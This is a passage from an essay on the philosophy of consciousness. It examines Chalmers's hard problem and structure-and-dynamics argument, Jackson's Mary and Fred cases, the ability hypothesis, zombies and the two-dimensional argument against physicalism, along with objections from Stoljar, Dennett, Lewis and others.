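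Chalmers says the same about the theory that Francis Crick and Christof Koch published in 1990. They proposed that groups of nerve cells firing together 35 to 75 times a second underlie consciousness, partly because this rhythm might bind the colour and shape of an object into a single representation. If it does, they may have explained binding, but not why binding should come with experience. Koch seems to have agreed. In a 1992 interview he suggested forgetting about subjective feelings for the time being, since they might have no scientific solution, and studying things like a person's ability to see a cappuccino and reach for it.

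The philosopher Patricia Churchland objected that scientists also understand the "easy" problems poorly, such as how the brain combines information from the senses to guide movement, so there is no reason to single one problem out as hard. Chalmers answered that his argument does not rest on ignorance. Nobody knows in detail how the brain guides movement, he said, but everybody knows that finding the mechanism would solve the problem. Finding a mechanism might not explain experience, though he allows that someone explaining a function might also discover how to explain experience. His reply answers the charge of arguing from ignorance, but it makes his argument depend on the claim that experience is not itself a function, which some philosophers reject outright.

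### The hard problem and Levine's gap

The hard problem and the explanatory gap are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as closely related. The hard problem is the question of why physical processing comes with experience at all. Levine's explanatory gap is a defect in one kind of answer, an account of the nerves that fails to make intelligible why a state feels as it does.

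If a basic law of nature linked certain brain processes to experience, someone who knew the law could answer the hard problem, at least in the way that physicists answer questions by citing a basic law. The explanatory gap would remain, because the physical account alone would not make the experience intelligible. Chalmers thinks the law would even explain why there is a gap, since nobody can deduce basic laws from anything simpler.

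The hard problem would arise even for a creature that had one unchanging sensation all its life, whereas Levine was mostly asking why a state feels one way rather than another.

Chalmers's wording of the hard problem can suggest that experience is separate from brain processes. In 2018, as Papineau quotes him, he asked why and how processes in the brain "give rise to" conscious experience, but the smoke that a fire gives rise to is something other than the fire. Tom Clark had complained in the 1990s that such phrases assume that experience and brain processes are two things. Chalmers replied that we can equally ask why certain physical systems are conscious, which does not assume this.

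### The argument in three steps

The reasoning so far makes up what Chalmers calls the explanatory argument. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function, and explaining these is not enough to explain experience, so no physical account can explain experience. But why think that physical accounts are so limited? He gives a more general argument in three steps:

1. Physical descriptions characterise the world in terms of structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and related and how the arrangement changes over time.
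2. Anyone who reasons from truths of this kind can reach only more truths of the same kind.
3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.

If all three are correct, P does not imply Q, and the perfect reasoner cannot deduce from the physical truths that anyone is in pain.

The claim about physical descriptions is easiest to see with mass. An electron has a mass of about 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, roughly 1/1,836 of a proton's, so the same force accelerates it about 1,836 times as much, and its gravitational pull is weaker by the same factor. Similarly, because of their charge, electrons repel one another, attract protons and follow curved paths in a magnetic field. Physicists have no further account of what mass or charge is apart from these effects. They represent the state of a quantum system by a vector in an abstract space and use an equation to calculate how the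 state changes.

In *Are observers reducible to structures?* (2024), the physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica similarly argues that physical laws express only relations, and that the same quantum state contains different patterns depending on which quantities one uses to describe it. Patterns that look like observers can appear in many of these descriptions. If all of them were observers, he calculates, an observer's memories of the outside world would be no better than random guesses. Our memories are better than that, so he concludes that there must be more to observers than their structure. One can resist this conclusion by holding that physics itself specifies which quantities are positions in space, so that the other descriptions are only mathematical rearrangements. Even if Stoica is right, what observers have beyond their structure need not be experience.

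John Conway's Game of Life, a simple computer model, illustrates the claim about deduction. Each square of a grid switches on or off depending on how many of its neighbours are on. From these rules one can deduce that a five-square pattern, the glider, moves diagonally, one square every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rules, so this is surprising, but a glider is only an arrangement of squares that changes in a certain way. Chalmers thinks that chemistry emerges from physics, and biology from chemistry, in this way.

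We could add to P every fact about the coffee drinker's nose and brain, down to the last molecule, but these facts would only describe where things are, how they affect one another and what happens next. None of them would seem to settle whether the coffee smells of anything to the drinker.

### Does physics describe only structure?

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar thinks much of the argument's appeal comes from the vagueness of the word "structure". In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, he tries three ways of defining the word precisely and argues that at least one step of the argument fails under each.

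The simplest definition of a structural truth is a truth about relations. On this definition, all three steps of the argument look false. Physics may well describe properties that are not relations. From the distances between points one can deduce the shape of the region they make up, and the region has that shape regardless of anything outside it. And some truths about experience are relational, for example that this pain is worse than that one.

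Torin Alter, who has given the fullest defence of the argument, replies that it requires only that truths about experience not be solely relational. "This pain is worse than that one" compares two things, but it is also about pain. Stoljar answers that "the Earth is heavier than the Moon" compares two things and is also about weight, so by this standard physical truths aren't solely relational either.

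Derk Pereboom improves the argument by distinguishing two kinds of intrinsic property. A table has its shape by itself, but only because its parts stand in certain relations, so he calls its shape comparatively intrinsic. A property is absolutely intrinsic if a thing has it by itself and it does not consist in relations among the thing's parts. On this version of the argument, physicists describe only relations and comparatively intrinsic properties, while experience involves absolutely intrinsic ones, so shape is not a counterexample.

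Stoljar, however, says it is an open question whether feeling as if one is touching velvet is an absolutely intrinsic property, since the feeling might consist in relations among parts of the brain. Pereboom at one point argued that the feeling seems simple when we attend to it. Stoljar replied that people cannot discover by introspection whether one property depends on others, and reports that Pereboom no longer relies on this argument. Pereboom also argued that we can conceive of all the relational truths holding without the feeling. In Stoljar's view, whether this is really conceivable depends on whether the feeling is absolutely intrinsic, so its conceivability can't be used to show that the feeling is intrinsic. This seems right, since Pereboom's step will convince only people who already find it conceivable that a brain like ours could lack experience.

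Chalmers has defined structural truths as those that can be stated with no specialised words except those of logic, mathematics, laws of nature, and space and time. To put a physical theory in this form, one replaces terms such as "mass" with descriptions of what mass does: there is a property such that the more of it a thing has, the less a given force accelerates it, and so on.

Stoljar's objection here concerns spatial words. In *Constructing the World*, Chalmers discussed the view that these words pick out whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. If that is what "square" means, "there is a square table" implies that there are experiences that squares cause. Some physical truths would then imply truths about experience, which Chalmers denies.

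In *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, Roelofs replies to an earlier version of this objection by Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers. Roelofs argues that a small change to one premise avoids the problem and is not ad hoc.

In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers gives several answers. His argument needs only one truth about experience that does not follow from P, for example a truth about what a dog smells, which has nothing to do with spatial words. He also thinks that our everyday words for space depend on more than the experiences it causes. His most useful answer distinguishes everyday concepts from those of theoretical physics. We can define mass\* as the property that plays the role of mass in the laws of physics, leaving out how heavy things feel, and do the same for space and time. A description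 in these terms mentions no experience, and Chalmers thinks it plainly doesn't imply any. For him, the fundamental gap is between structure and experience, and there is a gap between physics and experience because the concepts of physics are structural.

Stoljar thinks that such a thin description leaves out too much. The worry goes back to the mathematician Max Newman, who pointed out that if we describe the world using only logic and mathematics, we say nothing except how many things it contains, because any large enough collection can have the relations described. Adding words for laws and causes helps, but Stoljar holds that the result still falls short of what physicists tell us about the world. Chalmers replies that many philosophers of physics believe physics gives us only such a thin description.

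Others deny the first step for different reasons. Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, accepts that the argument is valid but denies that all physical truths are purely structural, pointing to everyday objects. A defender can answer that P contains only the truths of fundamental physics. Truths about tables either follow from P, and so add nothing to it, or involve how tables look and feel, and so already involve experience.

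Alter and Pereboom argue that one can restate the argument without claiming that physics is purely structural. One could say instead that, whatever physics includes besides structure, nobody has pointed to anything in it that helps to deduce experience. This claim is weaker than Chalmers's first step and easier to believe. But it applies only to current physics, while he meant his argument to cover any physics we might ever have.

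### Can anything else follow from structure?

Taken literally, the second step is false for a trivial reason. "The Earth is heavier than the Moon" entails that either the Earth is heavier than the Moon or someone is in pain, and this is not purely a truth about structure. Stoljar mentions this kind of case but sets it aside because his main objections are to the other two steps.

A more serious attempt uses representation as an intermediate notion. Many philosophers think that to have an experience is to represent the world as being a certain way, and that scientists can explain representation in physical terms. If so, one might deduce representation from P, and experience from representation. Chalmers replies that this argument works only by using "representation" in two senses. In the functional sense, a system represents smoke if it responds to smoke and produces suitable behaviour. The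 perfect reasoner can deduce that from P, but it leaves open whether the system has an experience. In the other sense, a person represents smoke if they have an experience as of smoke, and nobody has deduced that from P. Chalmers expects the same problem with any other intermediate notion, such as perception or information.

He thinks we can deduce facts about something from other facts only if our concept of that thing specifies what would count as a case of it. We can deduce truths about life because we know which functions count as being alive. But he thinks our concept of experience doesn't specify which structures would count as experience.

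It is hard to know how far to trust this. Chalmers and Jackson themselves argued that people can apply the concept of knowledge correctly without being able to define it, as in the story of Smith and the Ford. Perhaps the concept of pain also has conditions that we cannot state, and a perfect reasoner who knew all of P would recognise that they hold. Chalmers would answer that, however much physical detail we add to a case, we seem able to suppose that no one in it feels anything, whereas more detail does settle whether Smith knows. Most people who consider the two cases do see this difference, but it is a difference in how the cases seem to us. So the second step depends on the same intuition as the third, and on the further claim that a perfect reasoner would share it.

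### How much of experience is structure?

Experiences have some structure. Orange looks more like red than like blue, and colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness. The visual field has a left and a right, and one pain can be worse than another. Chalmers agrees that an account of how the visual system compares signals could explain many of these relations, but it would assume that the experiences exist.

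People can also share this kind of information. In *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, Kleiner (2019) distinguishes aspects of experience that researchers can match from one person to another from those they cannot. You and I can agree that orange is closer to red than to blue, although we may have no way to check that orange looks the same to both of us. Kleiner uses such relations to build mathematical models of experience, and takes no position on whether the unmatchable aspects exist because of how brains work or for some deeper reason.

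Experience may not consist entirely of such relations. Suppose someone rates how similar each pair of ten colours looks to them and enters the ratings in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet now has the same pattern of similarities as the person's experience of the colours, but nobody thinks it sees anything. It is fair to object that a spreadsheet lacks almost everything else that goes on in a visual system, including its links with memory, attention and action. But each of those links is another relation, and it is not obvious why adding enough of them should produce experience.

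Chalmers holds that the structure of experience is different in kind from the structure that physicists describe, because the likeness between red and orange is a likeness between two looks. This assumes that there are looks for the relation to connect. William Robinson thinks hues are what make experience hard to explain, because they have no structural expression. Chalmers finds this insightful but is not sure that it is a complete explanation. He wonders whether experience might resist physical explanation even if it had structure at every level, and is inclined to think the difficulty is that experience is intrinsic while physical concepts are relational. If someone showed that a shade of red is just its place among the other colours, the argument would lose its most natural example, though one could still ask why anything occupies that place.

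### Chaos, non-computable processes and quantum mechanics

Some people agree that ordinary neuroscience cannot explain experience and conclude that the brain must do something unusual. Chalmers asks why each proposed extra ingredient should account for experience.

One candidate is chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, which is why nobody can forecast the weather in detail months ahead. If brains are chaotic, that could help explain why people are hard to predict. But chaos would only tell us more about how a brain's state changes, and Chalmers observes that "from dynamics, one only gets more dynamics".

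The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematical insight involves processes that no computer program could carry out. His arguments are controversial, and even if they succeed, they show something about a cognitive function, namely how mathematicians reach their conclusions. One can still ask why a non-computable process should feel like anything, just as one can with a computable one.

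Quantum mechanics is probably the most popular extra ingredient. Chalmers jokes that its appeal comes from a law of the minimisation of mystery: consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious, so perhaps they have the same source. Some quantum outcomes appear random, and distant particles can be correlated in ways that no ordinary local cause explains. Features like these might help the brain make random choices or combine information, but these are functions too.

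In some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a conscious observer makes a system settle into one definite state. This gives consciousness a role in physics but does not help derive experience from physics, because these interpretations assume that conscious observers exist and use them to explain what quantum systems do.

None of this shows that the proposals are false. Experience might occur only in brains with a certain quantum process, and discovering that would be important, but the objection is that it would bring us no closer to deducing the experience from the process. Chalmers raises the same objection for every physical process, so no discovery about the brain could make him withdraw it. He thinks this is to be expected if the point is about concepts. Critics find it suspicious, because an objection that applies equally to every possible theory may reflect how we think about experience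 more than experience itself.

### A future physics, and which physics is meant

One can also hope that the missing ingredient belongs to a physics that nobody has thought of yet. There is a precedent in the nineteenth century, when physicists could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms and so added charge and electromagnetic forces to the basic ingredients of the world. Nagel wrote in 1986 that the difference between mind and matter is much greater than that between electricity and mechanics, and that we would need entirely new intellectual tools to deal with it.

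Anyone who appeals to physics in this debate has to say which physics they mean, which is difficult because of a problem known as Hempel's dilemma, after the philosopher Carl Hempel. According to Gyenis's *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025), Hempel was originally worried about whether all of science could use the language of physics, and later philosophers turned the dilemma against physicalism. If "physical" means what today's physicists describe, physicalism is very probably false, because today's physics is incomplete and likely to change. If it means what some future theory will describe, nobody yet knows what physicalism means. If it means what an ideal theory that accounts for everything would describe, physicalism is true by definition.

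The claim that experience can't be derived from physics faces the same problem. If "physics" means today's physics, the claim may be true without mattering much. If it means an ideal theory that includes everything, the claim is false by definition. Chalmers and Jackson avoid this second result by stipulating that nothing fundamentally mental counts as physics. We still don't know what the ideal theory would contain, and the structure-and-dynamics argument is supposed to show something about it in advance.

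Chalmers gives a reason to think that the argument also applies to future physics. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and dynamics, but nothing else. Physicists introduce a new property because it helps explain how things behave, and behavior is a matter of structure and dynamics. The introduction of electric charge fits this pattern, since charge explains how things move. A future physics could depart from the pattern in two ways. It might include experience as a basic ingredient, in which case experience would be assumed rather than derived. Or it might describe the inner nature of matter that underlies mass and charge, which leads to Russellian monism.

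In his 1997 reply, Chalmers uses much the same reasoning against the philosopher Colin McGinn, who thinks that physics does explain experience but that human beings can never form the concepts needed to see how. Chalmers argues that if the missing concepts are concepts of structure and function, they will leave the same gap as the ones we already have, and he does not see how physics could supply any other kind.

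Stoljar doubts that these are the only possibilities. He defends what he calls Nagelian monism, on which our ignorance of what an ideal physics would describe is enough to explain why experience seems not to follow from the physical truths. He thinks nobody has given "structural" a meaning that makes all three steps true, so he sees no reason to assume that an ideal physics will be structural in the sense the argument needs. His position leaves open the hope of deriving consciousness from physics but gives no indication of what the unknown properties might be. Chalmers's reasoning about how physicists work makes it unlikely that they will find properties of a different kind while trying to explain how matter behaves, though they might one day have some other reason to look.

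Gyenis tries to avoid Hempel's dilemma by comparing theories according to which regions of space and time they can tell apart. For example, if our theories about minds distinguish a room with a person in pain from a room with a person who is not, physicists can distinguish the rooms too, because the two brains will be in different states. Gyenis proposes that physics already makes all the distinctions that the other sciences make, even if it is incomplete. He argues from the history of physics that later theories keep the distinctions made by earlier ones, so future changes in physics would not undo this.

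His proposal lets physicalists make a definite claim without guessing what future theories will contain. But it is weaker than derivability. Someone who knew only P could describe the difference between the two rooms molecule by molecule and still might not be able to work out that anyone in either room was in pain.

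## Mary, zombies and the step from what can be known to what exists

Nobody knows P, so nobody can check directly whether Q follows from it. Philosophers have instead imagined characters who know P, or enough of it, and asked what those characters could work out about experience. They have also imagined worlds where P is true and Q is false, and asked whether the description of such a world contains a contradiction. If it does, a perfect reasoner could find it, and Q follows from P.

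### A mill and an archangel

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz told the oldest of these stories in *Monadology* (1714). He asked readers to imagine a machine that could think, feel and perceive, scaled up until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that work upon one another" and nothing that explained a perception.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* presents the mill argument as Leibniz's most famous argument against materialism. Crane, in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, doubts that Leibniz was aiming at materialism here, or writing about consciousness. By "perception" Leibniz meant the representation of many things by something that has no parts, and he thought people have perceptions they are not conscious of. On Crane's reading, Leibniz's point was that a machine cannot perceive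 because it is made of parts, and nothing made of parts can perceive.

Whatever Leibniz meant, the mill is a poor test of whether Q follows from P, because the visitor only looks around. As Crane recounts, the philosopher John Searle pointed out that someone small enough to walk around inside an H₂O molecule would find nothing there to explain why water is wet. Molecules do explain it, though, and a visitor who could also calculate could work out how huge numbers of them slide past one another and cling to skin.

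In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, the English philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) imagined a "mathematical archangel" with unlimited powers of calculation, who can see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. A chemistry book says that ammonia is a gas, contains three hydrogen atoms to one of nitrogen, dissolves readily in water, and has a pungent smell. If chemistry is just particles obeying simple laws, the archangel could deduce all of this except the smell. He could predict the changes ammonia causes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves. But he could not know that any smell would accompany them, let alone this one, unless he had smelled ammonia himself or someone had told him.

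Broad also thought that even an archangel might be unable to predict the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. Physicists soon made that look very unlikely, but this does not necessarily mean he was wrong about smell, because he treated the two cases differently. He saw nothing impossible in deducing chemical behaviour from particles, since behaviour consists of changes of position and arrangement, so he left that question to the evidence. He thought he had shown that smells and colours could not be deduced in this way, because they are not arrangements of anything.

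Broad's story still has a weakness. His archangel never gets to smell ammonia, so the story has no moment when he seems to learn something new. A physicalist can reply that the archangel *would* know the smell, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes the result as an impasse.

### Fred and Mary

*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson, begins with a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two heaps. If someone blindfolds him and shuffles the tomatoes, he sorts them into the same two heaps again. He says that they are two colours, as different to him as yellow and blue. Scientists could find out everything about his eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons then learned to give everyone a visual system like Fred's, people would be eager to see the new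 colour, which suggests that the scientists' knowledge had left something out.

Jackson then made the same point with ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical information about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes and call them "red". For Jackson, physical information included what brain states do as well as what they are made of. It seemed obvious to him that Mary would learn something when she left the room and saw a ripe tomato.

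The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* reports a survey in which 82 per cent of respondents said that Mary, while in the room, would not know what it is like to see red. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist, was in a similar position to Mary. He worked on the physiology of colour vision but saw no colours because his retinas lacked cones.

The knowledge argument, as philosophers call it, has four premises:

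1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical truths about colour vision.
2. When she sees red, she learns a further truth about colour vision.
3. She could not have deduced that truth from what she already knew.
4. If a truth about experience cannot be deduced from the physical truths, the physical truths do not necessitate it.

If Mary learns a truth she could not have deduced, then Q is not derivable from P. The stronger conclusion, that experience is not physical, also requires the fourth premise. Broad moved from the first conclusion to the second without considering that someone might accept only the first, and Chalmers thinks this is perhaps the biggest omission in Broad's argument. Jackson's wording also hid the difference. Terence Horgan pointed out that "physical information" can mean information in the language of physical science, or information about physical things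 in any language. Mary has all the information of the first kind, but it doesn't follow that what she learns is about something non-physical.

### Could Mary have worked it out?

Some physicalists deny that a lifetime of lectures would teach Mary all the physical truths. The philosopher Owen Flanagan thought everything might be physical even though the languages of the physical sciences cannot express all of it. What it is like to see red might be a physical fact that nobody can learn from a screen.

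Chalmers replies by using "physical" narrowly, for the truths of fundamental physics. Learning those does not seem to require seeing colour. If Mary knows them all and still cannot deduce what red looks like, Q is not derivable from P, even if other truths also deserve to be called "physical". So Flanagan's view is better understood as a way of resisting the strong conclusion.

Stoljar also applies his point about our ignorance of an ideal physics to Mary. We have not learned what she has, so we may not be able to say what she could deduce. Tom McClelland turns this into a dilemma. If we have some independent reason to think that a finished science would not imply the truths about experience, we don't need Mary. If we have no such reason, we should not trust our reaction to her story. I think McClelland is right about how much the story can show. The independent reason on offer is the argument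 that physics yields only structure and dynamics, and anyone who rejects that argument can reasonably distrust their intuition about Mary.

Dennett thought that the intuition comes from failing to take "all the physical truths" seriously. Suppose someone tries to trick Mary with a blue banana. She could scan her own brain, see that it is in the state other people's brains are in when they see blue, and announce that the banana is the wrong colour. Most people instead expect her to think that this is what yellow looks like.

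Perhaps she could, but she would be matching a name to a look she had only just come across. She learns from the scanner that *this* is what people call blue, a thought she could not have had in the room. Dennett's reply works only if Mary knows how blue looks before she sees it.

Some physicalists accept this and say that Mary could work it out and so imagine the colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this fits with another common assumption, that anyone can acquire physical knowledge whatever senses they have. A scientist born with no visual system could learn everything in Mary's lectures by some other means, and it is very hard to believe that she would then be able to picture blue. Dennett could say that we find this hard to believe because we cannot imagine knowing that much. Nobody can refute that suggestion by consulting their imagination, but he gives no idea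 of how the deduction would go.

### Has she only gained an ability?

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agreed that Mary learns something, but they held that she gains abilities rather than learning a truth. Someone who learns to ride a bicycle likewise gains an ability and need not discover any new fact about bicycles. On their view, knowing what it is like to see red consists in being able to recognise, remember and imagine it.

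Lewis's main argument for the ability hypothesis was that it explains everything its rival does and is compatible with physicalism. The rival view is that experience gives people a special kind of information, which he thought physicalists had to reject. This gives physicalists a motive for adopting the ability hypothesis, but anyone undecided about physicalism needs another reason to believe it.

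A person also sometimes seems to have the abilities without the knowledge, or the reverse. Earl Conee described Martha, who is very good at picturing a shade between two others that she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but is told that it lies midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine it, but until she does, she does not know what it is like to see it. Conversely, someone who cannot imagine colours could stare at a green lawn and know, while staring, what it is like to see green.

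Martine Nida-Rümelin's example of Marianna raises a different difficulty. Marianna starts out like Mary, then moves to a house full of abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, where nothing shows her what colour things are outside. She can now recognise, remember and imagine the colours she has seen. But when shown red, blue, green and yellow slides, she may still wonder which one matches how a clear sky looks to most people. When she finds out, she seems to learn a truth and not just a skill. Lewis could reply that she already had access to this truth as "the sky looks blue to people". But she could have believed that sentence in the black-and-white room without being able to ask her question about the slides.

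Coleman (2009), in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, argues that the hypothesis reverses the order of explanation, since people acquire these abilities by coming to know what an experience is like. That seems plausible, because we naturally say that Mary will recognise red next time *because* she now knows how it looks. Nearly everyone agrees that she gains abilities, and the cases suggest that she gains something else too, though none of them proves it.

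### Has she learned an old fact in a new way?

Suppose John is in Amsterdam and knows that John is in Amsterdam, but has forgotten that he is John and believes that he is in Venice. When his memory returns, he learns something he would express by saying "I am in Amsterdam". Many philosophers would say that this is not a new fact, but one he already knew and has come to know in a new way.

Most physicalists who write about Mary broadly agree that in the room she knew about a certain brain state under a neuroscientific description. Outside, they say, she thinks about the same state using a phenomenal concept, which she gained by being in that state herself. They accept the modest conclusion that she could not have deduced what she learns, but they reject the inference from "not deducible" to "not physical".

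John's case is of limited help to physicalists, because he lacked only a fact about which person he was, and the perfect reasoner already has facts of that kind. Physicalists therefore need another account of how one fact can be known in two ways when reasoning can't lead from one to the other.

Jackson had a more general answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Nobody can deduce that water covers most of the planet from the fact that H₂O does alone, because that fact is only part of the physical story. The deduction works once we add that H₂O fills the lakes, looks clear and does everything else that water does. Jackson concluded that a rich enough physical story always allows such a deduction, and that if physicalism is true, P is as rich as a story could be. So he thought a physicalist should expect Mary to be able to deduce what red looks like.

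### Why Jackson changed his mind

By the late 1990s Jackson had become a physicalist. He still thought that physicalism requires facts about experience to be deducible from physics, so he had to accept that what it is like to see red can be deduced this way. He could not accept the view that Mary learns an old fact in a new way.

In 1982 Jackson was an epiphenomenalist. He thought that physical events produce the qualities of experience, but that these qualities have no effect on anything physical. He compared them to images in a Western. We see Lee Marvin's fist move and then John Wayne's head jerk back, but the first image does not cause the second, because the projector and the film produce both. Similarly, he thought, events in the brain might produce both the hurtfulness of a pain and the cry, without the hurtfulness causing the cry.

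Jackson argues in *Postscript on Qualia* that seeing red leaves a trace in memory, which is why people know what it is like when they are not looking at anything red. A false trace would give them the same knowledge, so he thinks it was always a mistake to say that one must have seen red to know what it is like. Mary's change from not knowing to knowing will therefore have a purely physical explanation. Jackson adds a rough rule that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of the causes of those opinions requires. If physical causes fully explain what Mary comes to believe, she should not believe in anything beyond the physical.

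He had tried to answer this worry in 1982 by pointing out that a report in one newspaper can be good evidence of a similar report in another, though neither causes the other. He later thought the comparison failed, because we can infer one report from the other only if we know that a single event caused both, and we know that only because newspapers have effects on us.

Jackson also tried to explain why Mary seems to learn something non-physical. He came to believe that sensory experience gives us complicated, relational information about what is going on inside us, and gives it at a glance. We normally have to collect such information and put it together, as when we find out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year. Information we get at a glance is usually about simple properties, such as being round. So seeing red seems to acquaint us with a simple inner quality,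 and since no physical quality fits, we conclude that it is non-physical.

In 2003 Jackson combined this account with the ability hypothesis and concluded that Lewis and Nemirow were right about Mary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this step as unclear, since he could have said that she learns nothing.

Jackson's argument about causes is serious, and it counts most against the epiphenomenalism he used to hold. It is awkward to say that Mary knows about a quality if the quality played no part in her coming to believe in it or talk about it. But the argument assumes, as he says, that nothing non-physical affects the brain. It also gives a reason to think that the knowledge argument goes wrong somewhere, without supplying the deduction that he now says is possible. Chalmers replies to arguments of this type that if scientists can explain physically why people *say* they have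 experiences, an outside observer loses one reason for believing that experience is something more than the physical, but each person still has the reason their own experience gives them.

### Zombies and inverts

In 1982 Jackson chose not to rely on another argument, which starts from the premise that there could have been zombies. He thought this premise too easy to dispute, and noted that Robert Kirk, who had argued from zombies in 1974, had doubts by 1979. Chalmers made the argument famous in the 1990s.

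A zombie twin of the coffee drinker has the same molecules in the same places. It sniffs, smiles and says "coffee", but nothing smells of anything to it. Chalmers doesn't think that there are any zombies, or that there could be any under our laws of nature. His question is whether the idea contains a contradiction. One can ask the same about inverts, physical duplicates whose experiences differ from ours, so that ripe tomatoes look to them as unripe ones look to us. The conceivability argument runs as follows:

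1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers calls a claim ideally conceivable if reasoning alone could not rule it out, however good the reasoning. A flying pig is conceivable in this sense, but 2 + 2 = 5 is not. A wrong answer to a long sum is also inconceivable, even if it seems possible to someone who has not done the sum, because a perfect reasoner would reject it. So saying that P without Q is conceivable just means that Q cannot be derived from P. Someone who accepts that zombies are conceivable has accepted only the modest conclusion.

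One objection, suggested by Robert Van Gulick and others, is that zombies seem conceivable only because we have not thought hard enough or do not know enough about the brain. Chalmers answers that we could find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie only through some connection between the concepts of physics and the concept of experience, and he relies on the structure-and-dynamics argument to rule out such a connection. His confidence about zombies, like confidence about Mary, therefore depends largely on that argument.

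John Perry objected that people find zombies conceivable only if they already assume that experience has no effects. If smelling the coffee is part of what makes a drinker reach for the cup, then a drinker who smells nothing should not reach for it. Chalmers replies that someone can think experience has effects and still find zombies conceivable, because some physical events in the zombie world might lack a cause that they have in ours. This reply seems sufficient, since an uncaused movement would be very odd but not contradictory.

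Other critics are troubled that zombies would talk about consciousness just as we do. The coffee drinker's twin would insist that the coffee smells wonderful, and zombie philosophers would publish papers on the hard problem. Kirk later argued that if zombies were a coherent idea, we could not tell that we were not zombies ourselves. Chalmers admits that this is strange but denies that it is incoherent, and he thinks having an experience gives a person evidence that a zombie lacks. Critics can still ask how that evidence affects what the person says, which is close to the worry that changed Jackson's mind.

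Another objection is that nobody really imagines a zombie. On this view, we imagine a body and a brain, just as we do when we picture an ordinary person from outside, and then add the word "unconscious". Chalmers replies that people can conceive of a world without angels by leaving the angels out.

He adds that the argument would need only a conceivable physical duplicate for whom one spot in the background briefly looks a slightly different shade, not a zombie. This avoids difficulties about creatures with no experience at all, but Perry's question about causes remains, since even a small difference in shade should have some effects if shades have effects.

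### Water, XYZ and the two-dimensional argument

A well-known objection to the zombie argument is that conceivability does not imply possibility. Reasoning alone cannot show that water is H₂O, so it is conceivable, in the technical sense, that it is not. Yet Kripke argued that if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. If "pain is such-and-such a brain state" is a truth of the same kind, zombies are conceivable but impossible, and the zombie argument does not refute physicalism.

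Chalmers responds that people who conceive that water is not H₂O are imagining something like the planet mentioned earlier, whose liquid looks just like water but has a different chemical make-up. The example comes from an essay by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and philosophers call the planet Twin Earth and the liquid XYZ. A planet like that could have existed.

Chalmers's argument is called two-dimensional because whether Twin Earth has water depends on which of two ways we think about it. If Twin Earth turns out to be the planet we have always lived on, chemists who analysed our lakes would find XYZ, and we would have to conclude that water is XYZ, not H₂O. But if our lakes contain H₂O, as they do, and Twin Earth is only a way things might have been, then it has no water, just something that looks and tastes like it.

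So conceiving that water is not H₂O does lead to a real possibility, although Kripke is right that water could not have been anything else. It leads to a world that would make the sentence "water is not H₂O" true *if that world turned out to be ours*. Chalmers finds the same pattern in Kripke's other examples, including heat. He therefore proposes that whenever a claim is ideally conceivable, there is a possible world that would make it true if that world turned out to be ours. With this principle, he restates the argument:

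1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If it is conceivable, there is a possible world that would make "P is true and Q is false" true if it turned out to be ours.
3. If there is such a world, then either the physical facts of our own world could have existed without the experience, or Russellian monism is true.
4. If the physical facts of our own world could have existed without the experience, physicalism is false.

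He concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

The third premise needs the most explanation. The liquid on Twin Earth resembles water without being water, which raises the question of whether the zombie world merely resembles a world without experience. Chalmers thinks it does not, because, as Kripke argued, nobody can feel pain without being in pain. He concludes that if the imagined world seems to lack experience, it does lack experience.

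There is room for a difference on the physical side. Since physicists pick out mass by what it does, something else might do the same job in another world. Chalmers calls this "schmass", and calls whatever does the job of charge "schmarge". A world with schmass and schmarge in the right places would obey our equations, and its physicists would write the same textbooks as ours. If it turned out to be our world, every sentence in P would be true, but if it is only an alternative to our world, it contains no mass or charge, just as Twin Earth contains no water.

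Russellian monism avoids the conclusion at this step. It holds that physics describes only the structure of matter, and that matter also has an inner nature that is, or gives rise to, experience. A Russellian monist can allow that the zombie world is possible, and say that it has the same structure as ours but a different inner nature. Its lack of experience then doesn't show that our mass and charge could exist without experience. On this view, any world with both the structure and the inner nature of ours would have experience.

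Chalmers allows that Russellian monism might count as a kind of physicalism if the inner nature of matter is called physical, though he expects many physicalists to reject the view. The modest conclusion holds even if Russellian monism is true. P does not describe that inner nature, so someone who knew P still could not deduce that coffee smells of anything.

Other physicalists who find zombies conceivable have to reject the principle that every conceivable claim corresponds to a possible world. They have to say it holds for water and heat but fails for experience. Chalmers thinks this exception is arbitrary and that people make it mainly to save physicalism.

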